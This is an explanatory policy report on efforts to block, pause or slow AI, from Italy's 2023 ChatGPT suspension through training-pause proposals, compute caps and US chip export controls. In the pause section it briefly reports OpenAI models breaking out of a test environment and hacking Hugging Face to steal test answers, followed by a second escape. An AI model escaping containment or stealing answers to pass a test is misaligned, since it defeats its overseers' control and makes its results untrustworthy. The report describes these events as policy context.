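Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, so they looked at Google searches about VPNs. They used searches in other EU countries to estimate how many Italy would have had without the block. On April 3, the first working day of the block, Italian searches were 52 points above that estimate, on a scale where 100 is the country's peak for the period. The gap averaged 21 points over the week and faded by the end of the week.

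They also counted users of Tor, a free network that hides where traffic comes from by passing it through several volunteers' computers. People who want to hide that they are using Tor can connect through unlisted computers called bridges. The number of Italians using bridges rose by about 9 percent over the week, while the number using ordinary entry points barely changed.

These figures show that some people quickly tried to evade the block, but not how many succeeded. Google's scale does not give the number of searches, so the jump could represent a few thousand people or a few hundred thousand. Anyone who already had a VPN had no need to search for one. Searches may have faded because people had found a VPN or because they had given up. Tor use is a more direct measure of behavior, but Tor has few users, and the data do not show which sites they visited.

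Neither measure separates developers from students. Many companies forbid VPNs on their devices, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so evasion may have been more common at home than at work. The search data also weaken one of Bonabi and colleagues' checks, which relies on the first week being nearly free of VPN use, because searches peaked on that week's first working day.

Evidence from longer restrictions suggests that evasion can become routine. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China or Russia. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, in *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), searched the abstracts of scientific preprints for words that early versions of ChatGPT overused. They estimated that researchers had used ChatGPT in about an eighth of preprints by August 2023, and somewhat more often in countries without legal access. This shows that many people got past the restrictions. The restrictions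 may still have reduced use, since scientists who write English as a second language have more reason to use ChatGPT.

### Whether a block would hold today

The Garante relied on OpenAI's cooperation. According to The Decoder (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. A company with less to lose in Europe might not do the same.

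In January 2025 the Garante restricted two Chinese companies' use of Italians' data in the chatbot DeepSeek, which had been downloaded millions of times within days, according to Garante (2026). The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The order did not affect copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models that Italian firms ran on their own machines, because those copies sent no data to China.

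In March 2023, Italians had no open-weight model of comparable quality to use instead of ChatGPT. Now a national block would have to cover capable models that people have already downloaded. The government could ban their use, but it would have to inspect private computers to enforce the ban.

Search engines, word processors and phones now also include AI, often using a model from a company whose name the user never sees. Blocking one chatbot's website would leave these features running, as Italy's suspension of ChatGPT left Bing running in 2023. Blocking them all would require orders to hundreds of software companies, some of which would have to remove AI from programs that hospitals and banks use every day.

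In one respect, a block would be easier to enforce against employers than against individuals, who can get around it with a VPN. An insurer that processes thousands of claims a day has a contract with the developer and an Italian address, so the developer could close its account however it connected. Few large companies would risk an illegal workaround. A ban on hosted models could stop much of the business use that matters most for jobs, at least until firms moved to open-weight models.

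A block would also be more disruptive than in 2023, when most companies had barely begun to use AI and a developer could work without it for a month. An insurer that had already replaced half its claims handlers with AI could not rehire them quickly, so customers would wait longer for their money, and the government would soon face pressure to lift the block.

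## Proposals to pause or pace frontier training, 2023 to 2026

Italy's order cut people off from an existing model but left OpenAI free to train the next one. A training pause would instead leave existing models in use and stop developers from making more capable ones. Campaigners, AI companies and politicians have proposed several versions since 2023. None had led to a pause by early December 2026, so arguments about what one would achieve rest on theory rather than measured results.

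### The six-month pause of 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

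More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the laboratories did not pause training. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected them to, because executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

Even a company willing to pause would have had trouble complying, because the letter gave no way to measure whether a new model was more powerful than GPT-4. It also called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how to verify it, as Fortune (2023) pointed out.

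*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, would tie pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities rather than to a date. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Those experts may still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling in a new statement for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety reports that the statement had more than 50,000 signatories.

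### From a conditional promise to a bill

By early 2026 some company leaders were offering to slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office for a separate bill, cites two such offers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February.

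Anthropic adopted this as a company position on June 4. *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's model Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, and warned that AI might eventually design its own successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It made no commitment to do so if they did not, arguing that a pause by one company would mostly change who led.

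Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. In *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that a freeze would help Anthropic keep its lead in selling AI to businesses. That is a reason to distrust a pause that Anthropic designs, but it does not affect the company's evidence that AI is speeding up its research.

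In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A week later more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked only that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI research advances.

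The statement therefore asked for a way to slow AI development, without asking anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that many signatories did not want a pause. Others did want to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. The careful wording let both groups sign, along with Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the statement understated the danger. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

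Support at the top of the companies was stronger than the total suggests. Mowshowitz reproduces a tally, based on employee counts from LinkedIn, in which the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

On September 3, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California went further, calling on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate it themselves, and third parties would check that they kept to it. The legislators said they were turning to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

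Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the sponsor of the token tax, wanted the federal government to act instead. On September 23, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment.

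| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Its own frontier development, if rivals verifiably do the same | Not specified |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
| State legislators' framework, September 2026 | The pace of development at all frontier laboratories | When safety has clearly overtaken capability |
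| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Advanced AI development, and superintelligence | The pause ends once the department has rules; the ban is permanent |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence very broadly, including any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale match skilled people at many office tasks, so a strict regulator could argue that the ban covers them. A company that broke the law would face dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, so developers would probably avoid building any system that might be covered.

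The bill would have to pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to. A narrower bill, the Frontier Act, has not become law either. As introduced, it would let the government suspend work on models that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The training pauses that took place were decisions by one company, OpenAI. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training a second time, after its agents had escaped again. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, but this restricted the use of those models, not the training of their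 successors.

### Could the companies legally agree to slow down?

On September 12 Amodei published an essay proposing that the industry cooperate to slow development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counted this as an endorsement by the four biggest laboratories. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI.

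US antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then lose the protection of competition. Any company may still decide on its own to release a model later. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that an agreement to improve AI more slowly gives subscribers less for their money. They do not object to each company slowing down separately, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

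To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that an agreement existed. Four executives endorsed a slower pace on the same day, which may suggest one, but the companies had not announced a common limit on training. The legislators' framework would be more vulnerable to such a suit, because it calls for competitors to negotiate the kind of joint restraint that the plaintiffs say is illegal. The companies could defend such a deal on safety grounds, though US courts have been reluctant to accept that competition itself is too dangerous.

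Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Both can be right, because sharing safety research carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to release models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. A law setting the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

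### What builds up during a pause

A pause may delay AI by less than its own length because of overhang. Overhang is progress in chips and algorithms that builds up unused during a restriction and speeds up capability growth when the restriction ends.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that effective training power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows tenfold a year. Better chips and algorithms multiply it by four, and higher spending multiplies it by 2.5. Governments then pause larger training runs for six months. Spending on training stops growing, but engineers keep improving chips and algorithms.

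Chips and algorithms together improve fourfold a year, so they improve twofold during a six-month pause (√4 = 2). When the pause ends, a developer with the same budget as before can train with twice the effective computing power. Without the pause, that power would have grown by √10, or about 3.2 times. The developer is therefore behind by a factor of 3.2/2, or about 1.6. At tenfold annual growth, it takes about 2.4 months to grow by that factor, so every later model arrives about 2.4 months late. The jump in power when training resumes makes up the other 3.6 months of the pause.

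The answer depends on what really stops during the pause.

| What happens in the six months | Lasting delay |
|---|---|
| Developers save their money and catch up on spending at the end | None |
| Only spending growth stops | 2.4 months |
| Spending growth stops, and chips and algorithms improve at half speed | 4.2 months |
| All progress stops | 6 months |

Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, gives reasons why a pause could delay progress by less or more than expected. Better chips and algorithms make each training run more valuable, so investors may offer more money once the pause ends, which would shorten the delay. But researchers discover some methods only by training at the frontier, so a pause on large runs would also slow algorithmic progress. For example, training models to reason step by step would have achieved little at the scale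 of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

Calero expects the overhang to grow more slowly if a restriction lasts years. Chip makers improve partly by producing in large volumes, so weaker demand would eventually slow their progress too. But AI companies are now short of chips, and demand might have to fall a long way before manufacturers were affected.

### Critical windows

A delay is more useful at some times than at others. Calero uses the term "critical window" for the range of capability just before a risk becomes serious, in which preparation is most productive. In 2019, a researcher trying to prevent an AI system from evading human control would have had only GPT-2 to experiment on. A few months before a system that could evade control appeared, the same researcher could study similar systems and use capable AI to help with the work.

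If the window in the same illustration covers a tenfold range of effective training power, developers pass through it in one year when that power grows tenfold a year. If a policy holds growth to threefold a year, they take log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years.

| Policy | Months inside the window |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 12 |
| Six-month pause that ends well before the window | 12 |
| Six-month pause that ends just as the window begins | 8.4 |
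| Six-month pause that starts as the window begins | 14.4 |
| Growth held to threefold all the way through | 25 |

Calero's main argument against the 2023 letter is that a six-month pause at the level of GPT-4 would have come too early, when safety researchers had less to study. An early pause delays the window in which they have more to study but does not lengthen it. A pause that ends just as the window opens is worse, because capabilities jump when the pause ends and developers skip the first part of the window.

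The window's sharp edge exaggerates how much time the third policy would waste. In practice, six months spent just below the window would be nearly as useful as six months just inside it. Early time can also go to slow preparations that do not require a dangerous model to study, such as writing laws or training inspectors.

The 25 months in the last row would be difficult to achieve. In this example, better chips and algorithms alone produce fourfold growth a year, so developers would have to do more than freeze spending on training. They would have to cut it by a quarter every year to hold growth to threefold. Meanwhile, the cost of training a model at the bottom of the window would fall by three-quarters each year. After 25 months it would be about an eighteenth of its starting level, and many more companies and governments could afford it.

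Nobody knows where a window starts or how wide it is, and capability may not rise in step with training power. But a measure closer to what models can do gives a similar timescale. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, whereas it previously doubled about every seven. A tenfold increase takes about 13 months at the newer rate, down from about 23 at the older one.

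Calero warns that more time inside the window also gives criminals or rival states longer to steal a nearly dangerous model, and that spending that time without doing useful work could leave everyone worse off.

### A cap and tax on research compute

Because the timing is so uncertain, Calero prefers a limit that a government can tighten or loosen over a pause of fixed length. The limit would apply to all of a developer's research compute, because final training runs account for only about a tenth of it. That figure comes from an estimate for one laboratory in one year, with some support from Chinese companies' accounts. If a developer had 100 units of research compute and a law halved its final run from 10 units to 5, it would still have 95 units for finding better algorithms.

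Calero would combine three restrictions:

1. A hard cap on the research compute each company may use in a year, which the government could raise over time.
2. A tax just below the cap, with a rate that rises as a company gets closer to it.
3. A separate cap on any single training run, as a backstop.

Suppose the cap is 100 units and the first 60 are untaxed. The tax rate is 20 percent on units 61 to 80 and 60 percent on units 81 to 100. A company that uses 90 units pays tax worth 20 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6 = 10 units. The tax makes its next experiment cost 60 percent more, so the company runs it only if it looks valuable. At 100 units it has to stop, whatever it is willing to pay. The backstop prevents it from using all 100 units on one model.

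Calero uses both a cap and a tax because harms grow in different ways. If danger appears suddenly above some rate of progress, only a cap reliably keeps developers below that rate. A tax suits harms that grow gradually, because it discourages the least valuable research first and raises money for adaptation. Unemployment would need a different measure, and Calero suggests a capability-gated tax on deployment.

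A company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely. This would reward safety research, but regulators would have to decide what counts as safe enough, a problem Calero hoped to avoid. Experts cannot agree on the answer, which is part of the case for a general slowdown.

### Relabeled research, split companies and developers abroad

The simplest way around a research cap is to call research something else. For example, a model that writes synthetic data to train its successor is running inference, just as it is when it answers a customer. Calero would count such work as research if the company controls it and its results help research. An inspector could estimate a company's research compute by subtracting what it uses for customers from its total. A dishonest company could inflate the customer figure, but it would then need sales to match. The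 single-run cap also makes cheating harder, because a huge training run is harder to disguise as thousands of small customer requests.

A company could also split in two and claim a full cap for each half. Regulators would have to add up the compute of related firms, much as tax authorities already group related companies. Loose partnerships between independent companies would be harder to detect. Companies can also build on each other's published research, so ten companies under their caps could still advance the field quickly.

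The largest gap in a US cap is developers in other countries. The cap would not bind a Chinese laboratory, and an American company might move its research abroad. Calero answers that politics could change enough to allow an international agreement, or that the United States could gain a large enough lead to slow down alone, but neither condition held in late 2026.

An agreement between countries would work only if each could tell whether the others were complying. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that their inputs are general-purpose. Counting chips would not show whether a country was complying, because a data center can use the same chips to serve customers one week and train models the next. Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, but the inspectors and the trust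 behind such treaties took decades to develop. Countries would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

Overhang makes enforcement harder each year. In the earlier example, the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of four each year, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centers. A cheater would also gain more by breaking the limit later. Export controls on advanced chips can make cheating more expensive, but they do not monitor how owners use the chips they have.

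### When stopping completely is better

Calero accepts that a complete pause is the better choice in some circumstances. One is when harm jumps suddenly with capability, so that one more step could turn a harmless system into a catastrophic one. Slower development would only postpone that step. A pause is also better if tests give no useful warning that the step is near, since an adjustable limit on the pace of development works only if someone knows when to tighten it.

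Alternatively, safety work might not become much more productive as developers approach the danger, in which case an early pause would waste little. Securing today's computers might be an example, because engineers can do most of that work without a more capable model.

Finally, preparation may take too long. The Center for AI Safety expects it will take years to make computer security strong enough to contain advanced AI reliably. If the work takes five years and slower growth extends the time available from one year to two, preparation will still finish three years late. The summer's escapes make such a shortfall more plausible than it was in 2023, although the known damage was limited.

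### Rivals, concentrated power and lost benefits

The most common objection to any pause is that rivals would not join it. Many US companies and officials fear that if the US slowed down alone, China would take the lead. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, told SiliconANGLE that a global pause was "practically impossible" because the economic and military stakes were too high for any superpower.

Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that this may be too pessimistic. He imagines two countries for which the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if one country rushes to build superintelligence and succeeds, 60 percent if its rival gets there first, and 10 percent if both go slowly.

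The table compares the choices by the first country's average score. Survival scores 100 if that country leads the new world, 75 if the two countries share power, and 50 if the rival leads. Extinction scores 0. The averages assume that each country wins half the time if both rush.

| | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| First country rushes | 35 | 50 |
| First country goes slowly | 20 | 67.5 |

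The first country should rush if its rival rushes, but go slowly if its rival goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement to go slowly as long as it trusts the other to keep it. Hassabis and Amodei described this kind of preference when they offered to slow down if others did.

This works only if going slowly makes AI much safer. If the risk were above one in three even when both countries went slowly, the first country would score below 50 by waiting and would do better to rush. It also fails if one government does not believe in the risk, because rushing always scores higher when the chance of extinction is set to zero everywhere. President Trump, who rejected the companies' calls for regulation in September and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", seems closer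 to disbelieving in the risk than to Carlsmith's position.

A second objection is that a pause could concentrate power. Whoever enforced a worldwide limit would need to watch every large data center, and might end up controlling the only advanced AI. Carlsmith, who generally supports being able to slow down, considers this one of the most serious dangers of international restraint. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that treating extreme concentration of power as the only safe path is dangerous. Within one country, a freeze could also protect today's leading companies from competitors. David Sacks, an informal adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking rules for that purpose.

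How much a restriction concentrates power depends on its design. International inspectors could check how much computing power each country uses without building any AI themselves, much as nuclear inspectors do not run the reactors they visit. Calero's company caps would hold back the largest developers while smaller ones caught up. This would spread power more widely but also put dangerous capabilities in more hands, so a government worried about terrorism might prefer fewer developers.

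Delay also postpones AI's benefits. A model that would have helped find a cancer drug arrives later, and some patients die in the meantime. Training restrictions leave existing models available, so doctors and insurers could keep using them. The harm depends on how long the delay really is. If a six-month pause sets AI back by only 2.4 months, patients wait 2.4 months longer for the drug, but safety researchers gain little. A restriction that doubled the time inside the critical window would give researchers another year and make patients wait at least a year longer. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better-coordinated world would probably accept that trade as AI became powerful enough to transform society, but acknowledges that the practical drawbacks could sometimes outweigh the safety gained.

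## US chip export controls and limits on computing power

No government has capped or paused frontier training, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that training requires. These export controls come closest to a real test of slowing AI development. Developers need tens of thousands of these chips and cannot copy them as they could code or a research paper. Researchers can also compare restricted developers in China with unrestricted ones in the United States.

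The controls differ from a pause in two ways. They target one country, so American companies at the frontier could keep buying every chip they could afford. The US government also designed them to keep a military and economic lead, not to give safety researchers more time. The results can indicate how much a chip shortage slows a developer, but nobody expected the controls to slow development of the world's most advanced models.

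### Thresholds, and chips built to fit under them

The Commerce Department's rules score each chip by its "total processing performance", which is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992.

The first rule, in October 2022, required a license to sell China any chip that scored 4,800 or more for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials would normally refuse the license. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which had slower connections but nearly all the processing power of its best chip at the time, the H100. In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed test and added lower thresholds for some weaker chips. Nvidia then designed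 the H20, which scored just under one of those thresholds.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | License required since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 because of its slower connections |
| H20 | 2,368 | Allowed until April 2025, then again under license from that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Considered case by case since January 2026 |
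| B200 | about 36,000 | Officials presume refusal |

Other rules restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips and, from December 2024, exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips depend on. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules for a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration withdrew them in May, before companies had to comply.

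President Trump's policy on chip exports to China changed several times. His administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed it again within months in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* described the block as a step that might gain time but was not a strategy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of chips with a performance score of up to 21,000, a limit that included the H200 but excluded Nvidia's newer generation. A Chinese developer planning a training run two years ahead could not have known which chips it would be allowed to buy.

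### Seven percent of the largest data center

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares it with the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and progress.

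Huawei does not publish how many chips the site holds, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much electricity the buildings could use. They used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips probably filled each building when it opened. They estimate that the site holds about 113,000 chips with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

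A single site is weak evidence of a country's total capacity, and two other Chinese data centers may be slightly larger. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts total US capacity at roughly seven times China's. The gap in new production is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, cites a lower estimate for 2026, 1 to 2 percent of US output. The gap in total capacity is smaller because Chinese companies also own imported chips.

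Cottier and Bye report that the servers at Horinger are designed for both training and inference. The export controls therefore slow AI deployment in China as well as development, making it harder for the Chinese government to meet its targets for AI adoption.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Using data through about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, to be about eight months behind. Wang's estimate in November was six to nine months.

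Other figures suggest a smaller gap. DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a performance gap of around 3 percent.

The percentage is small partly because the best models get nearly everything right on older tests. CAISI scored models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were 3^(460/200), or about 12, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On an easy task that DeepSeek's model solves 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99 percent. The gap between the two models would therefore be 43 points on a test made up of the harder tasks and nine points on a test made up of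 the easy ones.

The measured gap also depends on which tests CAISI chose. Some were tests that developers could not have seen. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent. As a US agency, CAISI may have an interest in finding a large gap, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report.

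The gap between US and Chinese models also varies by skill. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of website coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed well below the most recent frontier models on hacking tasks. The hacking result is more relevant to a government worried about catastrophic misuse.

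The export controls probably caused only part of China's lag of seven or eight months, because Chinese developers also have less money. Kyle Chan, in testimony to Congress, compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with Microsoft's spending of about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The controls' effect can't be measured directly because there is no unrestricted China to compare with. The early rules were also weak enough that Chinese companies could stock up on H800s for much of 2023.

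### Why seven times the computing power is worth only months

Converting the gap in computing power into time resolves much of the puzzle. The discussion of training pauses used an invented round figure of tenfold annual growth in effective training power. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of its rival's power reaches the rival's present level in 12 × log 7 / log 10 months, or about ten months.

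| Rival's advantage in effective training power | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 6.5 |
| 7 times | 10 |
| 14 times | 14 |
| 25 times | 17 |

Doubling the advantage adds only 3.6 months to the lead, so a huge difference in chips can produce only a modest difference in models. If Chinese laboratories got 1.7 times as much out of each chip, a sevenfold disadvantage would produce a lag of seven and a half months, in the middle of Wang's range. This result depends heavily on the growth rate. At fourfold growth a year, a sevenfold gap would produce a lag of 17 months, and it would take much larger efficiency gains to explain how close Chinese laboratories are.

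Chinese laboratories have greatly reduced some of the computation their models need. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, describes a less computationally demanding form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token of a text to the others. Standard attention compares every token with every other one, so a claim file of 100,000 tokens requires about 10 billion comparisons. If software first picks out the 10,000 most relevant tokens for each token, the number falls to 1 billion. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories cut the calculations by a factor of about ten because they had too few chips to waste.

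Many Chinese laboratories publish their methods for using computing power more efficiently, and American companies can apply the same methods to far more chips. By pushing some of the world's best engineers to work on efficiency, the controls may have slightly sped up frontier AI development in the United States, which they do not restrict.

Followers also spend less than leaders because they can skip experiments others have already run. They can learn from the leaders' products as well as their papers. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of buying subscriptions to American models in bulk and training their own models on the answers. The agencies valued the capabilities obtained this way since 2024 at billions of dollars. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Anthropic wants the US government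 to stop this copying and tighten the chip controls, and it would gain commercially from both.

Training on the answers of American models helps Chinese companies stay close behind, but a company can learn this way only from models that are ahead of its own. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy, and China's progress would slow too, to the extent that it depends on American models. Opponents of a US pause often assume that China would continue at its present speed.

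### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Huang had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls.

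Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also described new software to help detect smuggling, but said that no company could stop it alone. Nvidia earns money on a chip wherever it ends up, so the company's own checks are weak evidence of how many chips are smuggled.

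The hearing did not establish how many chips had reached China, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) points out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors have documented much less smuggling. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

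Fortune has since put another smuggling scandal at $2.5 billion. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy 62,500 chips. If they were all H100s, they would equal about three-quarters of Horinger's capacity.

Chips are easier to smuggle because they are small and pass through many middlemen. A server fits on a pallet, and a buyer in one country can resell it to a company in another. American Action Forum notes that officials cannot track chips at scale and that buyers can use subsidiaries to conceal their identities. ChinaTalk argues that cloud companies should have to identify their customers, as banks do, because otherwise the US government cannot know how China uses computing power or gets around the rules.

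Chinese companies can also rent the chips without importing them. The export rules mainly govern where a chip is shipped, so a company in Beijing can train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei had sold about 690,000 H100-equivalents of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, by March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye's figures, which is less than the rented capacity estimated for that year.

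The United States has more control over chips that Chinese developers rent through cloud companies than over smuggled chips, which nobody can recall. If the government required cloud companies to close Chinese developers' accounts and refuse new ones, it could quickly remove much of this capacity, though some customers would move to firms that don't check their identities.

The controls do little to stop the use of Chinese models elsewhere. Many of these models are open-weight, and *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that the American chips and cloud services that give the United States its advantage also help the models spread.

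### Do the controls build up China's own chip industry?

Huang argues that the world's AI should run on American technology, and the usual case for selling chips to China follows from this. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they have to buy Huawei's. Their purchases fund better Huawei chips, and their engineers fix the software that makes those chips hard to use. After some years China no longer needs American chips, and the United States has lost both the sales and the ability to restrict them.

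Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Huawei has brought forward the release dates of its next chips.

But Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, largely because of the controls on chipmaking machines and memory. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Huawei will have an eleventh of Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and get a ninth as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia (1/11 × 1/9). Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have 11 times as much in total and reach only about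 11 percent.

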